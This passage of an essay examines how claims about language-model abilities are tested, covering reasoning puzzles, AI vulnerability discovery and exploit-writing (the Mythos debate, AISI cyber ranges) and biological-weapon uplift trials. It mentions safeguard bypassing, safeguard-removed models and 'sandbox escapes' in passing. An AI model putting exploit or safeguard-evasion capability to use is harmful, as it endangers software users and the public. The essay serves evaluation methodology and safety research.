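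In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a Spanish group (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation more directly. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then gave it the resulting position in a new prompt, so every answer was short. According to The Decoder's summary, the method worked reasonably well up to seven disks and broke down at eight. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they struggled from four disks, often making legal moves that went in circles.

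With only ten trials at each size, ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. Splitting up the puzzle may also have made it harder, since each new prompt started the model mid-puzzle without its earlier workings. Still, if answer length had been the main problem at eight disks, short answers should have helped much more than they did.

### River crossings that nobody could make

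Lawsen and Claude were right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three people, six or more pairs can't all get across under the rules. Apple had included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. For N pairs and a boat that holds k people, a solution exists only if k is at least 4 or N is no more than 2k − 1. Lawsen and Claude also wrote that models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but gave no example of a model doing this.

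Apple's revised paper drops the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. These puzzles have no solution, but the paper explains only that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size. Shojaee and colleagues are still right that removing these puzzles doesn't remove the collapse. Most of the models they tested were already failing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that puzzle but almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. So the number of moves can't be the only thing that makes a puzzle hard. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

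Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, and Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. This is less than a complete reversal, because they had to use a boat for four people, which makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Nobody ever leaves their partner, so the rule about other people's agents never matters. With 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings.

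The result shows that the model could follow a repetitive procedure for nearly 200 moves without a mistake, but it is weak evidence that the model can plan. Planning was harder with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Gemini used the most tokens and had its lowest success rates in those cases, and it did worst with five pairs.

Gemini easily solved the solvable puzzles with a two-person boat, including the largest, which has three pairs. Apple had reported widespread failure at that size. The Spanish group reused Apple's prompts with minor changes, so the improvement most likely came from the change of model. This part of Apple's result was therefore specific to the models it had tested.

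### A program instead of a list of moves

Lawsen and Claude also changed the answer format. They asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They report very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but give no exact scores and admit they ran too few trials for strong statistics.

Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, made a similar argument in a serious post, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. He asked why anyone should judge a language model without tools when ordinary chatbots can already run code. He also thought writing fewer tokens on the hardest puzzles might show good judgement, since listing thousands of moves by hand is a poor way to solve them.

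Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand when software can do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. They add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data.

A model could have memorised the program, so producing it is not proof of reasoning. But Apple's test has the opposite weakness. People who understand the Tower of Hanoi could still make a slip somewhere in 255 moves, and that wouldn't mean they can't reason. A version with one unfamiliar rule that makes the usual program fail would be more informative than either test. The model would have to work out a new method, and it could then use a program to carry out the moves.

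Apple's result holds up as a finding about some reasoning models of early 2025, which couldn't reliably list hundreds of exact moves without tools. It doesn't establish the "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" that the paper suggests current approaches may be running into. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study, so the result doesn't show how current ones do on the same puzzles.

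### Security tests with the right tools

Changing the tools made a large difference in a dispute about computer security. Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 tested whether language models could find and exploit certain memory flaws in software. No model came close to passing, according to SC Magazine's *google framework helps llms perform basic vulnerability research*.

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, described Project Naptime, an attempt to do better. They built a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. It was meant to help the model follow the systematic approach of a human security researcher. When they re-ran Meta's tests with it, scores rose by up to 20 times.

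A score can't exceed 100%, so one that rises twentyfold must have started at 5% or lower. Someone who saw only that starting score would have thought the models almost useless for the task. But the twentyfold gain is the largest, not the average, and any improvement on a low score looks dramatic as a ratio.

Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, succeeded on real software, which a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee. By November 2024 it had used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Willison (2024) notes that the flaw was found early enough to fix before the faulty code reached an official release.

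The case for allowing tools is much stronger here than for the Tower of Hanoi. Human researchers run code when they look for software flaws, and attackers would too, so nobody needs to know whether a model can find flaws without running any. An evaluator who used the original scores to judge the risk from attackers would have underestimated it.

### How long "can't" stays true

A better scaffold can show that an existing model was more capable than people thought. A correct negative finding can also go out of date when new models are released. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tried to measure how often this happens by retesting each of 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. Some of the findings concerned biases, flattery or weak safeguards rather than inability.

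For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to the results and read off how much of the original effect was left at the end of September 2026:

relative effect = estimated effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper.

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was, and 0 means it has disappeared. Queen and Zou count a finding as expired if the value is 0.2 or less. One finding, from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, was that 55% of the citations ChatGPT produced were fake. If the effect is the share of fake citations, the finding expires once the trend in that share falls to 11%. Recent models rarely invent citations, though some still do.

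| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards, inventing the names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favouring its own writing when judging, praising whatever the user prefers, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

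Most of the expired findings were failures of ability. The reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B can't work out that B is A, was among the findings that weakened. The findings that lasted were mostly about preferences and judgement, which makes sense because a model can become much more capable and still prefer its own style. But a finding's subject is only a rough guide to how long it will last. Three of the ten findings about models as judges and reviewers persisted or strengthened, not much more than the 22% for the whole set.

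The findings that no longer hold lasted an average of about 16 months after publication, according to the Russian science journalist Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic after about six weeks, but kept describing Black women in a stereotyped way for more than three years.

These percentages describe famous findings, and developers have more reason to fix a famous failure than an obscure one. They may also have trained newer models on the published examples, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", and repeating the original prompts wouldn't reveal this. An effect classed as expired can still be strong in individual models, because the verdict depends on a trend across all 20.

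An expired finding can still be an accurate record of an old model, even if it is a bad guide to new ones. The citation study tested a version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5, so results from newer models can't show that it was wrong. To show that the original result was an artifact, a sceptic would have to go back to the same model or the saved outputs, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with emergent abilities. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, recommends separating "historical measurement from current inference".

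Many findings are already old in this sense when they are published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found a median of 474 days between a model's release and the study's publication. The median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of an April 2026 journal article that concludes that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question, but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner finds the study interesting and well designed but objects to the general conclusion.

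A re-test with a newer model still has to address the original question. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes an Oxford study in which AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they asked their questions. The journalist Kevin Roose pointed out that the study had used only three models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Newer models might do better, but the finding was about what ordinary people get from these systems, so a good result with prompts written by experts wouldn't refute it. The re-test would need current models and the same kind of users.

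## Adding negative controls: claims about finding and exploiting software flaws

A negative control is a test case that contains nothing to find. Medical laboratories run known clean samples alongside patients' samples, because a test that always comes back positive will catch every sick patient and still be useless. Tests of whether an AI system can find security flaws need clean code for the same reason. In April 2026, a much-discussed re-test of claims about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview left this control out of its main experiment, and a critic noticed within two days.

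### Two skills in one claim

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said the model was a leap forward in discovery and exploitation. Discovery means finding a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. Exploitation means writing an attack (an exploit) that uses the mistake to crash the program or take control of it. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can usually repair a flaw without writing an exploit.

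The most striking figures were about exploitation. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced only two in several hundred attempts. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs and Opus 4.6 of none.

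To test whether the model could find flaws, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic had it search for ones that nobody had reported, which it couldn't have memorised. They put a program and its source code in a sealed-off environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a flaw. The model could run the program to check whether a suspected flaw was real. It first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and separate copies then started on different files. A final copy reviewed each report. The team say this turned up thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total.

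Outsiders could check very little of this, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so it can later prove it had them in April. It also paid security contractors to review 198 reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. This tests how well the model rates flaws, but doesn't measure how often it reports flaws in sound code. For flaws that corrupt a program's memory, Anthropic relied on an automatic tool that detects the corruption when the program runs. Anthropic says all 112 Firefox reports it had checked this way for Opus 4.6 were real.

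### One function instead of a whole operating system

AISLE sells a rival flaw-finding system, so it had an incentive to show that a restricted model wasn't necessary. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company tested eight cheap models on the flagship flaw from Anthropic's announcement, which was in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight found it. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

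The models had a much easier task than Mythos. AISLE gave the models only the function that contained the flaw, so they didn't have to search a codebase or even a file. It also told them what the function was for and which of its inputs came from the network. Mythos had to find the function first. Fort acknowledged that the experiments did not test discovery across a whole codebase. He argued that a good system around the model would narrow the search, so the remaining step was the one worth testing.

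The subtler OpenBSD flaw was harder for the models, even when they were given the right code. Only one of the eight worked out the whole problem, and another worked out most of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, declared the OpenBSD code secure. Many people summarised the post as "small models found what Mythos found", which was true of the FreeBSD flaw under favourable conditions but mostly false of the OpenBSD one.

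### The same function after the repair

Chase Brower, a reader, gave one of the small models the developers' fixed version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE called this a fair test, ran six of its models three times each on both the unfixed and fixed versions, and added the results to the post on 9 April.

| Model | Flawed code: raised the alarm | Repaired code: correctly raised none |
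|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

Three of the six models answered "vulnerable" whether or not the code contained the flaw. Their perfect scores on the flawed code are therefore no evidence that they recognised the flaw, since a program that always printed "vulnerable" would have scored the same.

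A false-alarm rate of 12 in 18 would make the models nearly useless for searching code for flaws. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a flaw. The models would flag it, but they would also flag two-thirds of the other 999, or 666 sound functions. Only one flag in 667, about 0.15%, would be correct. This is a more extreme form of the base-rate problem that made the face classifier unreliable. For even half the flags to be correct, the models could wrongly flag only about one sound function in 1,000.

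The false-alarm rate for ordinary code is probably lower. This was an unusually hard case, because a repaired function looks almost exactly like a flawed one and the prompt had invited the models to look for flaws. All 18 runs also used the same function. GPT-OSS-120b's perfect record is weak evidence of reliability, since three clean runs out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 sound functions with no false alarms.

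AISLE had included a different negative control from the start, a short piece of harmless code that looks flawed. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b all passed this control but failed every run on the repaired FreeBSD function. GPT-OSS-120b failed the control but got the repaired function right every time. A single control can't measure a model's general tendency to raise false alarms, and relying on this one would have led evaluators to choose the wrong models. The harmless code came from a well-known benchmark, so some models may also have memorized the answer.

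Security researchers had known about the problem for years. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Risse and Böhme had shown that leading detection models couldn't distinguish flawed functions from their repaired versions, and a dataset called PrimeVul had made such pairs a standard test. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) gave this test to four general-purpose language models, and each told apart fewer than 6% of the pairs. Guessing at random on each version would get both right about 25% of the time, so the models must often have given both versions the same verdict or no readable one. *TREAT* (2025) found that even the best models it tested did markedly worse on pairs than on single functions.

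Fort replied that the false alarms showed why the system around the model matters, since a later stage can filter them out. That's reasonable, but AISLE's first post hadn't tested such a filter.

### Putting the search back

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, another company that sells code scanners, restored part of the search by giving models the whole file containing each of the two flaws. It tested three leading commercial models of the time and two openly available ones, running each model eight times per flaw. None of the 80 runs produced a fully correct finding.

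Comparing results on the whole file with results on a single function is more informative. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 named the right function and part of the mechanism as its main finding in two of eight runs with the whole file, and in all eight when it saw only the function. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none of eight runs with the whole file and in all eight with only the function. With the whole file, it usually reached the right function, but only after reporting something else. AISLE's first test had therefore removed most of the difficulty, which was knowing where to look.

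Semgrep's headline result of zero understates how well the models did. The top grade for the FreeBSD flaw required a particular detail, and no model earned that grade even when shown only the flawed function. The scoring was also too lenient in one case, giving a DeepSeek answer on the OpenBSD flaw full marks because it contained the right keywords, although it concluded that the code was safe.

Eight failures in eight runs are compatible with a success rate of up to about 31%. Anthropic had done a thousand runs across many OpenBSD files and reported the best results. Semgrep couldn't run Mythos, so its test doesn't show how often Mythos would have succeeded in eight attempts on the same file.

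In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog I've done some things, a sceptical programmer tested whether other models could find nine flaws that Mythos had found. He suspected that Anthropic had limited access to Mythos because it was expensive to run. He gave each model the file containing the flaw and ran it once per flaw. GPT-5.5 found four of the nine. A small open model from Google also found four, with some extra attempts after crashes. The programmer had expected the models to do better, and he warned that his data were sparse.

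His result is some evidence that Mythos was unusually good, because he expected the opposite. But he chose the nine flaws because Mythos had found them, so Mythos was guaranteed to score nine out of nine. The test excluded any flaws that other models find and Mythos misses. Every re-test built on Anthropic's showcase examples is biased in Mythos's favour in the same way.

AISLE then tested a complete system, a simple scanner that Fort describes in *System Over Model*. The scanner sends each file to a cheap model, asks for flaws, and has the model review its own findings several times. Six models each scanned the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw three times before the repair and three times after it. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the flawed file and correctly didn't report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of the models had also taken the first test. Their score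 fell from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9 on flawed code and rose from 5 of 9 to 8 of 9 on repaired code. The repeated review made these models miss the flaw more often but removed most of their false alarms about it.

The new control counted only reports of the flagship flaw, so a run that raised five false alarms about other parts of the file still counted as correct. AISLE had also written the scanner after the flaw became public. The post reports no test on the OpenBSD flaw that most of the models had failed on earlier.

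When AISLE scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, hundreds of findings survived the filter. Staff reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of stronger coding assistants, and some were real. By the time Fort wrote, FreeBSD's developers had confirmed at least one previously unknown bug. That discovery is better evidence than any rediscovery, since nobody had told the models or the staff what was there. Computing for the whole project cost under $100, excluding the labour of reviewing the findings.

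For *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside security trainer counted the false alarms from AISLE's scanner by running it on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. With the first model, Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings passed the filter. He read all 30 and found one real defect, but it wasn't the one he was looking for, which the second model also missed.

He then repeated the runs. Gemma noticed the flagship flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, so its original miss had been bad luck. The second model's filter kept the flaw in 11 of 14 further attempts. Anyone who had stopped after one run would have wrongly reported that these models couldn't find it. The false alarms were the more lasting problem. He added a stage to check whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, which reduced Gemma's 30 findings to five, but he still had to check those by hand. He already knew which flaw that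 stage had to keep when he designed it, so it needs a test on flaws he hadn't seen.

### An exploit checks itself

False alarms matter much less in tests of exploitation, because if a model claims to have taken control of a program, the evaluator can run the attack to check. The repaired version of the program is a natural negative control, because an attack that depends on the flaw should fail against that version.

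The CyberGym benchmark uses this check. It gives a model a description of an old flaw and asks for an input that crashes the program, and it counts the crash only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that leading models can crash the programs more than 95% of the time if any crash counts. Without the control, the benchmark would give them credit for triggering the wrong flaw.

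The two skills therefore partly overlap. A model that can write exploits can use them to confirm the flaws it finds. Epoch AI suggests this is one reason Mythos has a low rate of false alarms. But as Semgrep points out, a system that reports only flaws it can exploit will discard real ones that it doesn't manage to attack.

AISLE barely tested exploitation. It asked the small models how they would attack the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which defences were missing. The models wrote fluent plans but didn't build or run anything. None proposed the step that Fort considered the truly creative part of Mythos's exploit, though several suggested other routes that might have worked.

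### Two versions under one name

The best outside evidence on exploitation came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no stake in whether the claim holds. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

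AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack on one cyber range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It couldn't finish a second range, "Cooling Tower". Both ranges lacked active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected networks that the attacker has already entered.

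OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later also completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 was on general release, so sceptics could reasonably ask why Anthropic had treated Mythos as so much more dangerous. But AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos, a version saved while training or development continued. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten.

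The comparison with GPT-5.5 was accurate for the early checkpoint, but Glasswing's partners were using a stronger one. Supporters of Anthropic's claim who cited the first AISI result as independent confirmation were also relying on the wrong version, which made their case look weaker than it was. The range results alone are weak evidence of how much the versions differed. A difference between three and six successes in ten attempts could easily be luck (the p-value is about 0.37), although the completions of the second range also suggest a real difference.

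Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score close to the maximum, caused a second confusion. Mythos succeeded every time on AISI's six longest single tasks. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on its token budget. Equal scores at the maximum don't show that two models are equally able, because the tasks can't measure differences above that level. A nearly perfect score also couldn't support Anthropic's claim of a leap, because it could show that Mythos had passed the level of the test but not by how much.

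Epoch AI tried to avoid both problems in June 2026. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into one scale, treated the two checkpoints separately and included newer, harder tests. It then estimated when models would have reached Mythos's score if the trend since early 2025 had continued. The April version was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

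The intervals overlap, so this scale alone leaves some doubt about the size of the gap between the two models. The estimate also depends on extending a straight line fitted to little more than a year of results. But it agrees with Anthropic's Firefox test and the later AISI results, and Epoch AI found large gaps between the models on the hard new benchmarks. Epoch AI called the evidence for a big advance in exploitation unambiguous. That seems fair for the direction of the change, but the seven-month figure is rough.

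### One flaw in curl, and then dozens more

Discovery was harder to judge because there was no unsaturated benchmark for it. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations published. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them, so the published counts can't separate the new model's ability from the increase in spending.

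The most cited evidence against the claim came from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to have someone with access to Mythos scan the code, and described the result in May 2026 on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. The scan report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. His team accepted one, of low severity, while three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

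He added that this was one codebase and that Mythos might do better elsewhere. Other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone. But the next release fixed 18 security flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, which contradicted some Mythos defenders' inference that almost nothing was left to find. The flaw in the title was clearly there when Mythos scanned the code in May, so the scan missed real flaws, though how hard its operator searched is unknown.

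AISLE followed up in August. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that Stenberg wrote publicly that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's security tool could find anything more in curl. AISLE then scanned the code and filed 29 reports, and within days curl's team accepted six of them as security flaws, all of low severity. This is AISLE's own account, but the test had two strengths that the company's first one lacked: Stenberg had posted the rivals' results before AISLE's scan, and curl's developers decided which findings were real.

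The advantage didn't last. In October, curl fixed 22 security flaws in one release, including one of high severity, as Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced. He had published only two flaws with that rating since 2021. The high-severity flaw in the October release came from OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service. In November the same service reported 45 more "vulnerabilities". Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* says the team accepted five as security flaws, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the situation backwards.

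The scanner pointed to a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but it greatly exaggerated how serious most of them were. If only security flaws count, it was right 11% of the time, a figure lowered by the curl team's recent decision to raise its bar for calling something a security flaw. Stenberg doesn't know which model the scanner uses, so its results can't be credited to Mythos, or to any particular improvement in the model or the software around it.

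Each of these scans also examined code that earlier scans had helped clean up, so the number of flaws each tool found depends on the order in which people ran the tools, as well as on effort and skill. The same is true of the tallies in Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, which credits AISLE and Anthropic with three published flaws each in FreeBSD. AISLE chose which releases to count, and nobody outside the two companies knows how much either spent on the search.

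Anthropic's totals are slowly becoming checkable. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that the company had claimed 26,153 findings by September and listed 2,736 of them in its public ledger. Developers had fixed 202 of them, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. The 202 fixes don't give a success rate, because most of the findings hadn't reached a developer. But the withdrawals outnumber the fixes, which is a good reason not to treat the 26,153 findings as confirmed flaws.

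### What is left of the claim

The claim about exploitation has held up. Independent tests support it, and the measurements improved when evaluators used the right checkpoint and harder tasks. Fort, the main sceptic, doesn't dispute it and says explicitly that AISLE doesn't claim to match Mythos at writing exploits. The figures describe a model from April 2026, and Anthropic has since released a successor that it says is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

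Mythos clearly found real flaws that people and older tools had missed for years, but no one has proved that it finds more of them than other systems would for the same money. AISLE's first experiment couldn't show that small models were just as good, because half the models in its control test never distinguished the flawed function from the repaired one. AISLE's later discoveries in FreeBSD and curl are much better evidence that a well-designed system can find serious bugs without a restricted model. A direct comparison would require giving Mythos and its rivals the same unfamiliar code and budget, and having the code's developers judge the reports without knowing which system wrote them.

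Anthropic's case for limiting access depends less on this unresolved question than many people in the debate assumed. Attackers don't always need to find new flaws, because many users are slow to install fixes for publicly known ones. A model that reliably turns known flaws into working attacks would be dangerous even if it found no more new flaws than competing models.

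## Adding a control group: claims that AI helps people make biological weapons

A claim that AI helps people cause harm also needs a control, in this case a group of people who attempt the same task without AI. Anyone with a search engine can find a great deal of published biology, so learning something dangerous from a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot made a difference. The question is one of uplift, how much better people do with an AI system than with the tools they already have:

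uplift = success rate with AI and the internet − success rate with the internet alone.

Suppose 60% of people with a chatbot complete a task. If 10% of people with only a search engine complete it, the uplift is 50 percentage points, but if 55% do, the uplift is 5. Without an internet-only group, researchers can't tell these cases apart.

### Two exercises with no search-engine group

Two studies in 2023 drew wide attention although neither had a control group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help with causing a pandemic. Based on what the chatbots provided in an hour, the researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

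*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the ordinary model and one retrained to remove its safeguards. This comparison can show what the safeguards do, but not whether either version is more useful than a search engine.

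The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn noticed the gap while following the citations on biological risk in a policy paper about openly released models. The resulting post, *Propaganda or Science*, argues that an AI system adds to the danger only if people can't easily get the same information elsewhere and a lack of information is what stops them. Neither study had tested the first condition. If the main obstacle is laboratory work or getting materials, better explanations may not add much to the danger.

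Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. According to a passage quoted in the post, they claimed only that models make the information quicker and easier for non-experts to understand, not that it was unavailable elsewhere. That is plausible, but it is still a claim about uplift, so testing it requires the same control group.

1a3orn also reported that a handful of Google searches turned up most of the alarming material from the MIT exercise. But someone who has read the paper, unlike a novice, knows what to search for. The criticism shows that the two exercises couldn't measure uplift, but it doesn't show that the uplift was zero.

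### Twelve teams and a hundred volunteers

The research organisation RAND added the missing control group in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and each wrote a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person over seven weeks. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, and RAND combined the two scores so that a plan had to do well on both to get a high overall score.

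Teams with a language model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so chance could easily explain the difference. None of the plans was good enough to work. RAND concluded that the models could not help people plan such an attack.

Twelve teams are too few to support that conclusion. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of a model, so the models could have helped noticeably. One model also refused many questions, and an attacker might have found a way around the refusals.

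RAND later added a team with experience in bypassing safeguards, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all. RAND reviewed the chat logs and attributed the team's success mostly to careful reading of academic papers rather than better use of the models. The score may also be inflated, because the judges didn't discuss the team's plan as a group, a step that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reasonably concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

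OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, and graders scored the answers out of ten without knowing which came from GPT-4 users. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

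The experts' larger gain from AI could have come from their knowledge or from using a less restricted model than the students did. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'.

The grading could also hide progress because, as Walsh pointed out, someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps they got right. Walsh was wrong, however, to object that OpenAI had used only one threat scenario, since each of the five tasks concerned a different agent and process.

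### A correction that may have hidden the effect

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had understated what its model could do, whereas sceptics usually argue that a company has exaggerated. He had no new data and objected to one step in the statistics, the Bonferroni correction.

The Bonferroni correction reduces false positives by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. A single test at the usual threshold of 0.05 has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. With 50 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups of people, which makes 50 comparisons, so a full correction would require a p-value below 0.001.

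A stricter threshold also lowers a study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. With 25 people in each group, a test like OpenAI's would detect a real effect of 0.7 standard deviations almost 80% of the time without the correction, but less than a quarter of the time with it.

Marcus argued that the study was about one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, so it needed only one test and no correction. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. Marcus was right that the correction suited a different question. It makes sense for finding out which tasks GPT-4 helped with, but it is a poor way to find out whether GPT-4 helped overall. OpenAI also wrote that missing a real risk may be much worse than raising a false alarm, which is a good reason not to use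 such a strict threshold.

However, the uncorrected result isn't as strong as Marcus made it sound. Researchers can safely use a single test only if they choose it before seeing the data, and OpenAI doesn't say that it chose total accuracy as its main outcome in advance. GPT-4 made no clear difference to three of the five measures: innovation, time taken and how hard people found the tasks.

Marcus also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it reached a high score. He compared this to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, it could have come out ahead on every task for that reason alone.

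His most striking figure is that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to succeed on one task. It comes from four of 25 experts succeeding with GPT-4 and one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about 17% of the time. He also complained that OpenAI hadn't named its statistical test, but OpenAI stated in an appendix that it used one-sided t-tests.

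GPT-4 probably helped people a little with these written tasks, and OpenAI's summary was too reassuring. But statistical significance doesn't show whether the help mattered. A gain of less than one point out of ten could be statistically significant and make no practical difference, and a gain too small for the study to detect could matter if it got one capable person past a critical obstacle.

### Stronger safeguards without a definite answer

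Anthropic has also run controlled trials, in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Removing the safeguards avoided the refusals that complicated the RAND study.

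*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes these trials as showing notable uplift. But a trial with ten people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is very large. When a trial this small finds a significant effect, it tends to overestimate the effect's size, because a smaller estimate wouldn't have been significant.

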